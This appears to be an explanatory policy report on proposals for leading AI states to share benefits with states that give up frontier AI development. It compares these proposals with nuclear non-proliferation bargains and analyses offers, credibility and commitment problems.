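# Offers to share AI benefits with states that forgo frontier AI development

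## What the offer is and where the idea comes from

Under a proposed bargain between states, a state or coalition whose companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, would share benefits with a state that agrees not to develop it. The benefits could be use of the leading side's models, computing power, money, or a place in a joint research institution. The receiving state would also accept some way of checking that it complies. It is called a laggard state, which means only that its AI developers are behind the leaders or that it has none.

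The leader wants fewer places from which a dangerous system could come. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) worries about engineered pathogens, AI agents that people cannot control, and states that loosen their rules to attract capital and talent. The state that accepts the offer gives up some benefits of AI that it might have wanted. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) gives this loss of benefits as the reason most proposals to limit AI development expect the limits to end. The shared benefits therefore have to make up for a real loss, though perhaps a temporary one.

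### A country that uses AI but does not build it

A country of ten million people might rely on AI every day without ever having made a model of its own. For example, its health ministry might run a telephone line where rural nurses describe patients and an AI model built abroad suggests what to check next.

A foreign company trained the model. Its engineers ran vast amounts of text and other data through specialised chips and adjusted the model's internal numbers until the answers improved. Those numbers are the model weights, and whoever holds them can run the model without the developer. Running the finished model to answer a nurse's question is called inference. Compute means both the chips and the operations they perform. Training a frontier model takes an enormous, concentrated amount of compute, while inference for one hotline takes a little at a time and grows with the number of calls.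 Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* lists compute, better algorithms, and larger, better datasets as the causes of recent progress.

The ministry's software sends each question to the company's data centre and receives an answer, an arrangement known as hosted access, so the ministry does not hold the model's weights. The company can watch the traffic, filter the replies, slow the service down or end it. If the ministry had downloaded an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights, it could run the hotline on its own servers, and no foreign company could switch it off. But it would also be hard for anyone to supervise, and IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace.

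Even hosted access can help a state build AI as well as use it. The ministry's engineers could save many of the model's answers and train a smaller model on them, a technique called distillation. They would then own a model they could run without the supplier. Capability transfer means passing on the means to build or independently run frontier AI, whether or not the supplier intends to. A supplier that wants restraint in return has to worry about this with every benefit it provides.

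### Aid, export and compensation

The same hotline can reach the same country in three ways, and much writing on "benefit sharing" runs them together.

A foreign government might pay for the hotline as development aid, to save the lives of patients in poor districts, and attach no condition about AI. A company might sell it as a commercial export, perhaps with cheap credit from its home government, which would want its own firms to supply the market rather than a rival country's. Or the country might have a national programme to train a large model, or the means to start one, and agree to give that up in return for a package that includes the hotline. This report covers only the third arrangement, compensation for forgoing development.

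Aid, exports and compensation for forgoing frontier AI are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the recipient country starts a large training run of its own. An aid donor has no grounds for complaint, and an exporter may lose a customer but has no claim against the country. A state that paid compensation can say that the country broke their agreement, and can stop paying.

Benefits could also be offered on other conditions. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary by Clare, Manning and Dennis of work at the research organisation GovAI, gives making access conditional on common safety rules as one possible motive for sharing. A state under such rules may keep building frontier AI as long as it does so carefully. This rewards states for accepting regulation, and a state that must stop altogether will presumably want more in return.

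Clare and colleagues also raise the objection that benefit sharing in general may prove redundant. Users in over 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and the price of hosted access to advanced models has been falling fast. This is good news for an aid donor, since the people it wants to help get access anyway, but a serious problem for a state offering access as compensation. A state has little reason to give up a national programme for something anyone can buy at a modest price. The offer's appeal depends on the outside option, meaning what a state can get if it refuses, and that option gets better as the open market improves.

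A second difficulty, which money does not obviously solve, is that some advocates of benefit sharing want it so that more countries can develop their own AI and stop depending on foreign systems. A government with that aim would see the hotline as a sign of that dependence. Clare and colleagues point out that sharing arrangements can create dependencies that the leading states may then use, and that leaders pursuing geopolitical goals may consider this an advantage. An offer of compensation has to persuade a government to accept more of the dependence that these advocates want to reduce.

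### Benefit sharing and power sharing

How much the leader must give depends on how much the other state is giving up. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the United States might offer, distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing gives others AI's products, proceeds or uses without much changing the balance of power between giver and recipient. Power sharing gives them control rights or capabilities that do change it.

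The nurses' hotline, cheaper medicines and a yearly payment from AI profits are all forms of benefit sharing. Unmonitored use of the leader's strongest model would be power sharing, as would a binding vote on whether the leader may train the next one. A seat on an advisory panel counts as benefit sharing unless the panel can make decisions. According to the essay, the boundary is blurry, because a very large payment that the giver can never take back also starts to shift power.

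The argument for sharing power as well as benefits is that a share of power is harder to take back, which makes it worth more to the recipient. If the United States offered China only benefits in return for stopping development of extremely advanced AI, China might fear that the United States would later break the deal and keep sole control of the technology, leaving China with little to show for having stopped. The promise would lack credible commitment, meaning that China would have no strong reason to believe the United States would honour it once doing so went against US interests.

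Recipients value benefits that the giver cannot revoke, but those benefits are also dangerous to the giver, which would rather provide ones it can withdraw. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave the agreement and keep the compute and the model weights. The conflict is mild for a country with no frontier programme to surrender, because hosted access may be a fair exchange for a promise that requires it to give up little. It is severe for a state with a strong programme, which would have to give up much more.

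### Who leads and who is behind

In late 2026 American companies, led by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, still build the strongest models, and Chinese developers come next. Clare and colleagues describe AI development as concentrated in a few high-income countries and China, which leaves most governments in roughly the same position as the imagined health ministry.

The gap is narrower than that concentration suggests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) estimated in its November update that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. That estimate is about a year old, but if the lag is still similar, a state with enough chips and no domestic developers can run a model close to last year's best without anyone's permission.

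The leaders have a firmer hold on chips. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its allies in Asia and Europe contributed more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. China was already trying to build its own supply chain. Laggard states therefore differ greatly in what they could bring to a negotiation. China has developers close behind the leaders, and Taiwan and the Netherlands control links in the supply chain on which the leaders depend, while the country with the hotline has neither advantage.

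### The nuclear model

The idea of offering technology in exchange for restraint comes from nuclear diplomacy, and writers on AI often name their proposals after its institutions, as in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

Accounts of the idea usually start with Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace Speech* (1953), which he gave to the United Nations General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He said that the American atomic monopoly had ended several years earlier and that the knowledge would eventually reach other nations, possibly all of them. He proposed that the governments "principally involved", including the Soviet Union, contribute uranium and fissionable material from their stockpiles to an international agency. The agency would guard the material and allocate it to agriculture, medicine and above all electricity for the "power-starved areas of the world".

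Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, and her co-author describe the initiative as a grand bargain in which nations accepted oversight and limits on weapons in exchange for peaceful technology. That is a fair description of the eventual outcome, but Eisenhower proposed no such trade in his speech. He asked the nuclear powers to give up some nuclear material and asked nothing of the countries that would receive it. He even saw it as an advantage that the plan could begin without a worldwide inspection system, which would have provoked suspicion.

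The conditions on nuclear assistance came in stages. The 1956 statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) entered into force on 29 July 1957. Article II gives the agency two aims: to enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity, and to ensure, so far as it can, that its assistance does not further any military purpose. To meet the second aim, the agency applies safeguards, which are inspections and accounting to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Under the statute, safeguards cover what the agency supplies or supervises, and extend to a state's other nuclear work only at the request of the state or of the parties to an arrangement. A government could therefore accept assistance and leave its other nuclear work uninspected.

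This arrangement was weak because two processes used to make reactor fuel, enrichment and reprocessing, can also produce material for nuclear weapons. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that most reactors burn, above the 0.72 per cent found in nature, typically by repeatedly spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most commercial reactors use fuel below 5 per cent, according to the IAEA's *What is Uranium?* (2023), while weapons-grade uranium begins at about 90 per cent, according to WTOP's *A primer on uranium enrichment as Iran's nuclear program faces scrutiny* (2026). Reprocessing chemically recovers uranium and plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and both can go into new fuel. Separated plutonium is also one of the two materials a state can use to make a nuclear weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Considerations for Reprocessing of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2025)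 explains.

A government can therefore build either kind of plant for electricity and later use it for bombs. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which three governments opened for signature on 1 July 1968, was meant to address this problem. Its core is an exchange between states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 and all other states.

Under Article II, the others agree not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them. Under Article III, they accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities, a much wider requirement than the 1957 arrangement. The article also bars all parties from selling them such material, or the equipment for producing it, without safeguards.

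In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits all parties to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. Parties able to help must also co-operate in developing peaceful uses, especially in states without nuclear weapons and with regard to the needs of poorer regions. Article VI adds a political commitment by every party to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament.

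The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines what states give up more precisely than what they are promised in return, a difference that matters for anyone drafting an AI offer. Inspectors can test whether a state has diverted plutonium, and each safeguards agreement has to enter into force within eighteen months of the start of talks. The promises in Articles IV and VI contain no quantities or dates, so a state that feels it has received too little would struggle to prove a breach. The most specific benefit is in Article V, which promises access to peaceful nuclear explosions at a charge that excludes research and development costs, but few states would now want it.

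States can leave the treaty on three months' notice if they decide that extraordinary events have jeopardised their supreme interests. It originally ran for twenty-five years, after which the parties had to decide on its future, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons therefore lost a renewal date they could have used to press for what Articles IV and VI had promised them.

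Nearly every state has joined the NPT, with India, Israel and Pakistan among the exceptions (Geo News, *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations*, 2026). But the bargain is under strain. The May 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Much of the dispute concerned Iran. Many states wanted the conference to express concern at the IAEA board's finding that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement, and Iran replied that the United States and Israel had attacked nuclear facilities that were under safeguards. In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (2026) described continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which together make up the whole exchange.

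The treaty also differs from the AI offer in what the weaker side gives up. A state that signs it renounces nuclear weapons but keeps its nuclear industry. The text does not mention enrichment or reprocessing, and a state that honours Articles II and III may build plants for both. Hatz and her co-author observe that AI lacks an obvious equivalent of weapons-grade material, and O'Keefe that AI chips have a far wider range of harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. The leading state therefore has to ask the other to forgo building the most capable general-purpose systems, including those it would have used for civilian purposes such as helping nurses. A closer nuclear parallel is the fuel-supply guarantee, a promise of reactor fuel meant to spare a state from making its own. Hosted access to AI corresponds to the delivered fuel, and a domestic training programme to the enrichment plant.

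The comparison is further complicated because the AI frontier moves every few months, whereas a ban on nuclear explosives covers the same thing today as it did in 1968. If an agreement sets a fixed limit on the compute a state can use to train a model, the state falls further behind each year it complies. If the limit rises with the leaders' best systems, the state may eventually build what the leaders feared when they made the offer.

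## Who has proposed such offers, and on what terms

Most writers who propose sharing AI's benefits between states want states to build frontier AI under common safety rules, not to stop building it. This avoids the problem of setting a limit while the frontier moves. A few do want some states to stop. The proposals can be compared by who pays, who gives something up, what they give up, and what they get in return, though several writers specify only some of these terms. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, offers nothing to states that stay out of frontier AI.

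### Payment for following safety rules

O'Keefe, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, published *Chips for Peace* in July 2024. A state that joined his framework would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits, and helping to keep high-risk systems away from states outside the framework. He wants the regulation to be narrow, so the framework leaves a model to national law if tests show that it does not meaningfully add to the risk of a catastrophe. Governments would identify the relevant developers by monitoring the companies that use the most cloud computing.

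Under O'Keefe's proposal, the states that stand to gain most from frontier AI, which in 2024 meant above all the United States, would have to fund programmes for other members, especially in the Global South. Each recipient could choose from subsidised use of frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity set aside for inference, help in building its own expertise, and cash. He wants the likely recipients to take the lead in drafting these terms, partly because he understands why some of them feel that benefit-sharing programmes like the IAEA's have fallen short.

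No member has to abstain from frontier AI. A company in a member state could train the strongest model in the world if it met the standards. O'Keefe wants to keep non-member states from building high-risk systems, but he offers them no payment for this, only the possibility of joining. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

This would be a very good bargain for the country with the nurses' hotline. It would pass a law about models that none of its companies can build, help enforce some export controls, and get cheaper use of the model behind the hotline. The benefit to the United States is less clear.

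Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes using access to advanced AI chips as the reward. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* calls for an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor developers and spread benefits, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. Under a supporting Secure Chips Agreement, the states that make the most advanced AI chips would sell them in large quantities only to states the agency had found to be following its standards. Only a few suppliers would have to agree, because the crucial companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

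The rules would apply to training runs above a compute threshold. When Belfield was writing, in September 2024, several governments had settled on roughly 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about five times his figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. He wants the threshold to rise over time so that it covers only a few developers. He and his colleagues estimate that the chips in question make up under 1 per cent of high-end chips and around one in 400,000 of all chips, so a state that refused to join could still buy ordinary computers. It could not rely for long on a stockpile of advanced chips, since new generations make old ones uncompetitive within years or even months.

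The supplier states pay very little under this scheme. Countries that comply get permission to buy chips, but they still pay for them. The agency would also help countries with skills and computing infrastructure, but Belfield leaves open what poorer countries outside the leading alliance could bargain for. He suggests one precedent, the biodiversity agreements under which countries provide genetic resources and share in the benefits. Training data for AI models might play the same role as genetic resources.

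Chip access makes little sense as an offer to a state that will not build frontier AI. Belfield's proposal would reward states for developing AI safely, whereas an abstaining state has agreed to do without a cluster large enough for frontier training. Such a state might still want chips to run finished models, but the supplier would then have to ensure that nobody used them for training.

The threat behind the scheme also weakens if a developer can rent chips it cannot buy. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on export-controlled American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. American law covers the sale of the chips but not their remote use. O'Keefe would extend the controls to large amounts of cloud computing for this sort of reason. Belfield states a further assumption, that frontier AI will keep needing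 enormous amounts of compute. He thinks a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's, in a data centre that draws 5 gigawatts. He accepts that his case would be much weaker if developers found much more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many sites.

Belfield comes closer to offering benefits in return for abstention in a separate proposal for a joint frontier project led by the United States. The project might eventually get priority access to all the most advanced chips, so that allied states and companies would join it instead of competing, and they would receive access to its models. China would not be included. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* says that an international project would make a formal benefit-sharing agreement more likely than a US government project would.

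### Asking rivals to stop

In his widely read essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI, in part by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use its military superiority as a stick and offer a share in the benefits of AI as a carrot. He compares this offer to the nuclear programme Atoms for Peace.

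Amodei attaches two different conditions to the benefits. Most countries would receive them for supporting the coalition's strategy of promoting democracy, and he does not ask these countries to forgo AI. The coalition's worst adversaries would come last, when they had few friends left. Amodei expects them to see then that they would do better to give up competing with the democracies and take the benefits. He does not define competing, so a government that wanted to train a large model for its own hospitals could not tell from the essay whether it would have to give that up.

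Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed such an offer in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Under his plan, the United States would develop superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, together with close democratic allies. It would offer a different deal to a much wider group of countries, including some that are not democracies. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with them and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would refrain from superintelligence projects of their own, make safety commitments about the AI they deploy, and accept restrictions on uses with military potential.

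Of these proposals, Aschenbrenner's is the closest to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He says who abstains and from what, and he adds a security promise that the treaty lacks. But a state could keep its promise to forgo superintelligence and still train models just short of it. The parties would therefore need to agree on where superintelligence begins, and inspectors cannot measure it as they measure uranium-235. Like the treaty's drafters, he is also much less specific about the benefits than about the restraint.

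Amodei and Aschenbrenner both want the leader to be well ahead before it makes an offer to its main rival. Aschenbrenner would approach China once it was clear that the United States would win. Waiting lets the leader offer less, because a rival that expects to lose has worse alternatives. But the offer then comes too late to prevent the race, or any corner-cutting by the leader along the way.

In *Sharing the AI Windfall*, Michel Justen looks for bargains that could be struck earlier, and he sees two uses for them. They could bring states into a coalition with common safety rules, an approach he models on O'Keefe's framework. They could also protect the American lead, so that the leading developers can slow down for safety research and careful testing without falling behind.

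In this second use, the United States asks different things of competitors and allies. A competitor would stop "certain high-risk advanced AI development" and would not try to steal model weights. In return, it might receive specialised models that are more useful for defence than for attack. An ally such as Taiwan would help secure the chip supply chain and support tougher sanctions and export controls on competitors, but would not give up any AI development. In return, it would receive more American protection and money.

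Justen does not say which development counts as high-risk, and he declines to propose a particular agreement because too much about future AI is uncertain. He does give the fullest list of possible payments, which he sorts into four clusters:

- **Money and resources.** The United States could give aid to governments or directly to their citizens, perhaps as a percentage of the profits of some AI-driven index. It could also offer energy, electricity grids or cheap disaster insurance.
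- **Frontier AI.** This includes monitored use of advanced models, models built for one purpose such as healthcare, and compute that serves only for inference.
- **Seats at the table.** Foreign governments could add their own tests for American models, receive regular updates on American AI development, or join working groups on safety and ethics.
- **National security.** The United States could extend its protection, in extreme cases including its nuclear umbrella, or help with counter-terrorism and with defences against missiles and biological weapons.

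He adds some promises that fit none of these, such as an American undertaking to give up certain surveillance or trade practices.

Much of what is offered has little to do with AI, which may be its main strength as compensation. Clare and colleagues doubted whether anyone would need to share AI models that users can download free or rent cheaply. But no company sells security guarantees. However, the benefits a state cannot get elsewhere tend to demand the most from the giver. Helping a country's hospitals run an AI model costs the United States some money, while protecting that country might one day require it to go to war.

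Justen also questions whether the United States government has the benefits to give. AI profits may go mainly to the companies, leaving the government with more tax revenue but little else to offer. Offering model access would then require a close partnership between the government and the developers, and he thinks some such partnership could form within a decade. O'Keefe raises a similar concern about funding, since arms control bodies have always been short of money and he sees no guarantee that governments would be more generous this time.

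Justen's historical precedent is the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped Western Europe recover after the Second World War. The United States gained stronger allies and markets for its goods. The plan shows how a leader can benefit from generosity, but it is a weaker precedent for rewarding restraint, since Justen mentions no technology that the recipients had to renounce. He also recognises that the second use could go wrong even if the other side kept its promise, because an American project with a secure lead might use that lead to build new models faster than anyone could make them safe.

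### One ceiling for leaders and followers

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, made the most ambitious proposal of 2026 in *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A. *AI 2040* tells a story year by year, but its authors describe it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It appeared on 9 July, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), and they were still revising it in late September.

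Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the Plan A scenario but does not count as a co-author, explains its terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips. They would also track down existing chips (the forecasters think they could find 98.5 per cent of them) and move them into data centres that each side could audit. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but only below a capability ceiling that both governments would raise at the same time.

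In the mid-2030s the two governments would hold the ceiling on AI capability at about the level of the most gifted humans and use AI at that level to work on making stronger AI safe. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040, ten years later than the authors expect without such a deal.

Plan A avoids the problem that a state falls further behind each year it honours a fixed limit, because its ceiling applies to the leaders too. Neither power pays the other money. Alexander thinks China would agree because it is behind, and an enforced limit on both would give it time to catch up.

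The same feature makes it hard to win support for the plan in the United States. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that China would get access to algorithms, time for its companies to catch up, and eventually a place near the frontier. He thinks these are the concessions Washington would be least likely to accept. If the agreement preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. So there may be no division of the gains that both governments would agree to, however well the inspections worked.

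The scenario cannot settle this dispute because it assumes that the American government makes only good choices, though it tries to portray China's behavior realistically. A columnist in Semafor compared the result to a fairy tale in which leaders put aside politics and greed. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal* argues that under the agreement either power could fairly easily cripple the other's economy, though its own would suffer afterwards. A government that accepted the deal would be exchanging a vague risk from AI for a definite one from its rival.

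At some point the United States and China would bring in every other country as an observer without a real vote. The observers would agree to follow the rules, including one that all parties confine AI-assisted industrial growth to heavily monitored special zones. In return they would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems, and a share of the wealth that AI produces.

Alexander does not think the two powers need to offer even this much. On Astral Codex Ten, he calls the offer "a nice gesture", since no other country can do much with AI. He does not say how large the share would be, but he gives figures for the yearly dividend for citizens, which would rise from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for a steep fall in prices. Rodriguez and Cox summarise Plan A as spreading the technology's power widely, but on Alexander's account the observers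 receive benefits and very little power.

The chip supply chain is one reason to doubt that the other countries matter so little. Alexander says that the relevant companies are in the United States, in China, or in "client states kept on very short leashes". Belfield thinks many of the same states have bargaining power. He imagines the Netherlands and the East Asian chipmakers joining with British and Canadian researchers and with countries that have plenty of electricity to run a project without the United States. He concedes that this would be a poor second best, because the East Asian states depend on American protection against China. But even the possibility might get these countries better terms than observer status.

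Alexander gives the second reason. He warns that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that hardware of the kind universities own may eventually be enough to train a dangerous system. At that point a country of ten million people could do a great deal with AI. Sharing wealth with it would no longer be just a gesture, because the two powers would need its restraint.

### Controls without compensation

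Anthropic published its 2028 paper in May 2026, two months before Plan A. The paper describes one future in which the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead of China in AI and another in which China has nearly caught up. To reach the first, Anthropic recommends stopping chip smuggling, the use of foreign data centres to get around export controls, and the distillation of American models by Chinese laboratories. It also wants the American government to promote exports of American AI.

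China would receive no compensation for staying behind. Anthropic expects a large lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade, and it supports talks with Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic does not say what Beijing would have to do or what it would get in return. Other countries appear in the paper mainly as allies and customers, which would buy American AI as an ordinary export without being asked to give up their own programmes.

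Anthropic, which Amodei runs, refers to his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* for its account of what AI could do for the economy and society. The company keeps the essay's idea of a democratic lead that rests on control of chips but leaves out the offer to adversaries. Amodei proposed making that offer only once the lead was secure, so leaving it out does not amount to withdrawing it.

Anthropic has a reason to think that denying China computing power will be enough. It cites an analysis that puts the Chinese company Huawei's output of computing power at only 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If that is right, the United States would be compensating China for forgoing something it could not build anyway. Yet Anthropic also estimates that American models are only "at least several months" ahead of Chinese ones, and it blames smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation.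 Current export controls have therefore not restrained China much, and the case against compensation depends on much better enforcement. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the question, because it competes with the laboratories it wants to hold back.

### What the leader gets for its money

Anthropic's omission and Alexander's "nice gesture" suggest an objection to all the proposals. The leading state already has the best models and its allies control the chips, so it could refuse to sell to anyone it distrusted and keep its money. Sharing would cost money and might help other states build the systems that worry the leader.

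O'Keefe thinks sharing is a moral imperative, but his case does not depend on that. He argues that it would serve American national security, because China already offers poorer countries technology and development projects in ways that he thinks undermine American aims on human rights and democracy. A credible plan for shared prosperity would give those countries an alternative. He also argues that sharing would compensate states for the burden of regulation, which would persuade more of them to regulate. This matters because a catastrophe that began in a country with lax rules could reach everyone.

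Competition with China is a good reason for the United States to share AI benefits but a poor reason to attach conditions. If an American company and Huawei were competing to supply the nurses' hotline, asking the country to promise never to build a frontier model would not help the American bid. O'Keefe recognises that Chinese aid may come with fewer conditions, and he concludes that the American offer has to be ambitious. Competition therefore means the United States has to offer more in return for restraint.

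His argument about regulation is stronger, especially for the states in the chip supply chain. Export controls only work if those states co-operate, and he expects them to want more say as the controls become more important. He adds that the framework will be much weaker if China succeeds in making its own chips and is not a member.

This gives the leader a reason to make its offer early. While it and its allies control the chips, it can get some restraint by refusing to sell them, and sharing benefits in exchange for restraint looks wasteful. If that control weakens, the leader will need to share benefits to get restraint, and it will have less to offer. Amodei and Aschenbrenner draw the opposite conclusion about timing, because they expect the lead to grow. Much of the disagreement over whether to share therefore depends on different forecasts about who will control the chips.

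### The terms side by side

Of the seven proposers, only Aschenbrenner asks other states in general to give up a kind of AI entirely. Amodei asks this only of adversaries, and less specifically, while Justen would have competitors stop some high-risk work. O'Keefe, Belfield and the AI Futures Project ask only for rules under which development can continue, although the AI Futures Project would set a ceiling for everyone. Anthropic makes no offer. Even among people who want to share AI's benefits, then, only a minority propose the full bargain, in which a state gives up frontier AI in return for compensation.

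| Proposal | Who pays | Who gives something up | What they give up | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Keefe, 2024 | States that gain most from frontier AI | All members | Freedom to build frontier AI without safety rules | Subsidised models, inference capacity, training, cash |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | The United States | A wide group of countries, and later China | Their own superintelligence projects | Peaceful benefits and a promise of no offensive use |
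| Amodei, 2024 | A coalition of democracies | Adversaries, once isolated | Competing with the democracies | A share in the benefits of AI |
| Justen, undated | The United States | Coalition members, or competitors | Unregulated development, or some high-risk development | A choice from the four clusters |
| Belfield, 2024 | Nobody directly, since buyers pay for the chips | States that want advanced chips | Large training runs outside agreed standards | Permission to import the chips |
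| AI Futures Project, 2026 | The United States and China | Both powers, then all other countries | AI above a shared ceiling that rises over time | For other countries, data centres, AI access and a share of wealth |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Nobody | China, through export controls and not by agreement | Access to advanced chips and American models | Nothing |

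## Whom to approach and how much to pay

A government that is thinking of giving up its frontier AI programme has to compare two uncertain things, because the programme may fail and the leading state may not deliver what it promised. If the government can put a number on each outcome and cares only about the average result, it accepts an offer when

*value of the offer × chance of delivery > (chance of success × prize) − cost of the programme*

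The prize is what the government would gain from a successful frontier programme. The right-hand side is what the programme is worth to the government at the time of the offer, which is also the smallest offer it will accept in return for stopping.

If the prize is worth 1,000 and a programme costs 60, in arbitrary units, a state with a 5 per cent chance of success can expect to get back 50 and lose 10. It would do better to stay out even without payment, so paying it to stay out achieves nothing. A programme makes sense only when the chance of success is above 6 per cent, and the country with the nurses' hotline is probably well short of that.

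A state with a 40 per cent chance can expect 400 in return for the 60 it spends, so its programme is worth 340. Suppose the leader offers this state ten yearly instalments of 50. They add up to 500, but each is paid only if the arrangement is still in force at the end of that year. If the arrangement has a 90 per cent chance of lasting each year, the first instalment has a 90 per cent chance of being paid, the second 81 per cent and the tenth only 35 per cent. The offer is then worth about 293, so the state refuses. If the yearly chance is 95 per cent, the offer is worth about 381 and the state accepts.

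A less trusted leader can compensate by paying more. It would have to offer about 58 a year with a 90 per cent yearly chance of survival, and about 45 with a 95 per cent chance. Bell et al. (2023) expect something similar in American nuclear diplomacy. They argue that the sources of past American success against proliferation have all weakened, so the United States will find such deals harder to make and uphold and will have to "pay more" for those it makes.

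### Which states have restraint to sell

The question of whom to pay also arises in nuclear diplomacy. *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel, 2019) analyses a bargaining game with no fixed end in which one state may build nuclear weapons and a rival wants to prevent it. The first state does not build, and receives no concessions, if the rival can credibly threaten preventive war or if the weapons cost too much. Otherwise, the rival immediately offers concessions that match the value of the programme, and the first state accepts them.

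Few states are in the middle on frontier AI. In their GovAI report on benefit sharing, Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues listed the United States and China as the main frontier AI states in January 2025, and added that companies in France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates were trying to join them. A leader that wants to trade benefits for restraint would start with that list. Most other governments would like a share of AI's benefits but have little frontier development to give up. Some could offer other things, such as a place in the chip supply chain or a willingness to adopt safety rules, but that would be a different bargain.

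The leader could have to pay more states as programmes become cheaper. If better algorithms and cheaper chips cut the cost of a programme from 60 to 20, the state with a 5 per cent chance of success would have a programme worth 30, and the leader would have to start paying that state too.

Spaniel's first case, the threat of war, has no obvious use against a laggard state's AI programme today. *Sharing the AI Windfall* raises the opposite possibility, that China strikes American data centres to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage. If Washington took that seriously, it would have another reason to pay.

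In practice the leader has to guess the other state's chance of success, while that state knows more about its own laboratories. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, describes the resulting trade-off in bargaining between states. A larger offer is more likely to be accepted, but it leaves less for the side making it. Suppose the leader thinks a state is equally likely to have a 10 per cent chance of success, which makes its programme worth 40, or a 40 per cent chance, which makes it worth 340. An offer of 340 would be accepted in either case but would overpay by 300 half the time. An offer of 40 would be refused half the time and so would cost 20 on average. The larger offer is better only if a programme that goes ahead would harm the leader by more than 640.

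Guesswork about who could reach the frontier also gives weak states a reason to exaggerate their capabilities. To get paid, a government could announce a large computing cluster or recruit well-known researchers, even if it didn't expect to get there. A chapter published by the Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes the nuclear version, in which a state uses its capacity to build weapons as leverage over a much stronger one. A few nuclear weapons would offset much of the stronger state's conventional power, so the stronger state has a reason to make concessions before the weaker one builds them.

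Bas and Coe developed a theory of when a deal can end a state's pursuit of nuclear weapons and found support for it in the historical record. Deals are most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, but the threat behind it is also more severe, because cheating would bring immediate conflict, not just sanctions. A state that expects a generous late deal will refuse an early one and keep building.

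The same thing could happen with AI. A state with a 10 per cent chance of success has no reason to accept an offer of 40 today if it thinks that two more years of work will raise its chance to 40 per cent and the leader's offer to 340. Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who would approach the main rival late, expect that rival's chances to fall instead.

### The commitment problem

These examples used a fixed yearly chance that the agreement would survive, but in reality that chance would depend on how much the leader still needed the other state's restraint. At signing, the other state has researchers, chips and a plausible route to the frontier. Five years later, its best researchers may have moved abroad and its methods may be several generations old, while the leader has kept advancing. The leader could then stop paying at little risk. The other state can foresee this, so it may refuse to sign.

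Powell formalises this commitment problem for war, but his reasoning applies to any costly way of securing a share of something. A national AI programme is one, because it duplicates the leader's spending. In Powell's model, two sides are dividing a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions, and one expects to be stronger later. To keep the other from acting now, that side must promise at least as much as the other could secure by acting. Once it is stronger, it may want to "renege on the promised transfer".

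In the AI case, the leader is the side that expects to be stronger later, and the other state's bargaining position is strongest while it still has a programme. Suppose the benefits the two states could divide are worth 1,000 today, with 100 arriving this year and 900 later. Suppose also that once the other state stops, the leader can take 700 of the later benefits whatever the agreement says. The leader can then credibly promise at most 300, made up of this year's 100 and the remaining 200. The other state's programme is worth 340 to it, so it refuses.

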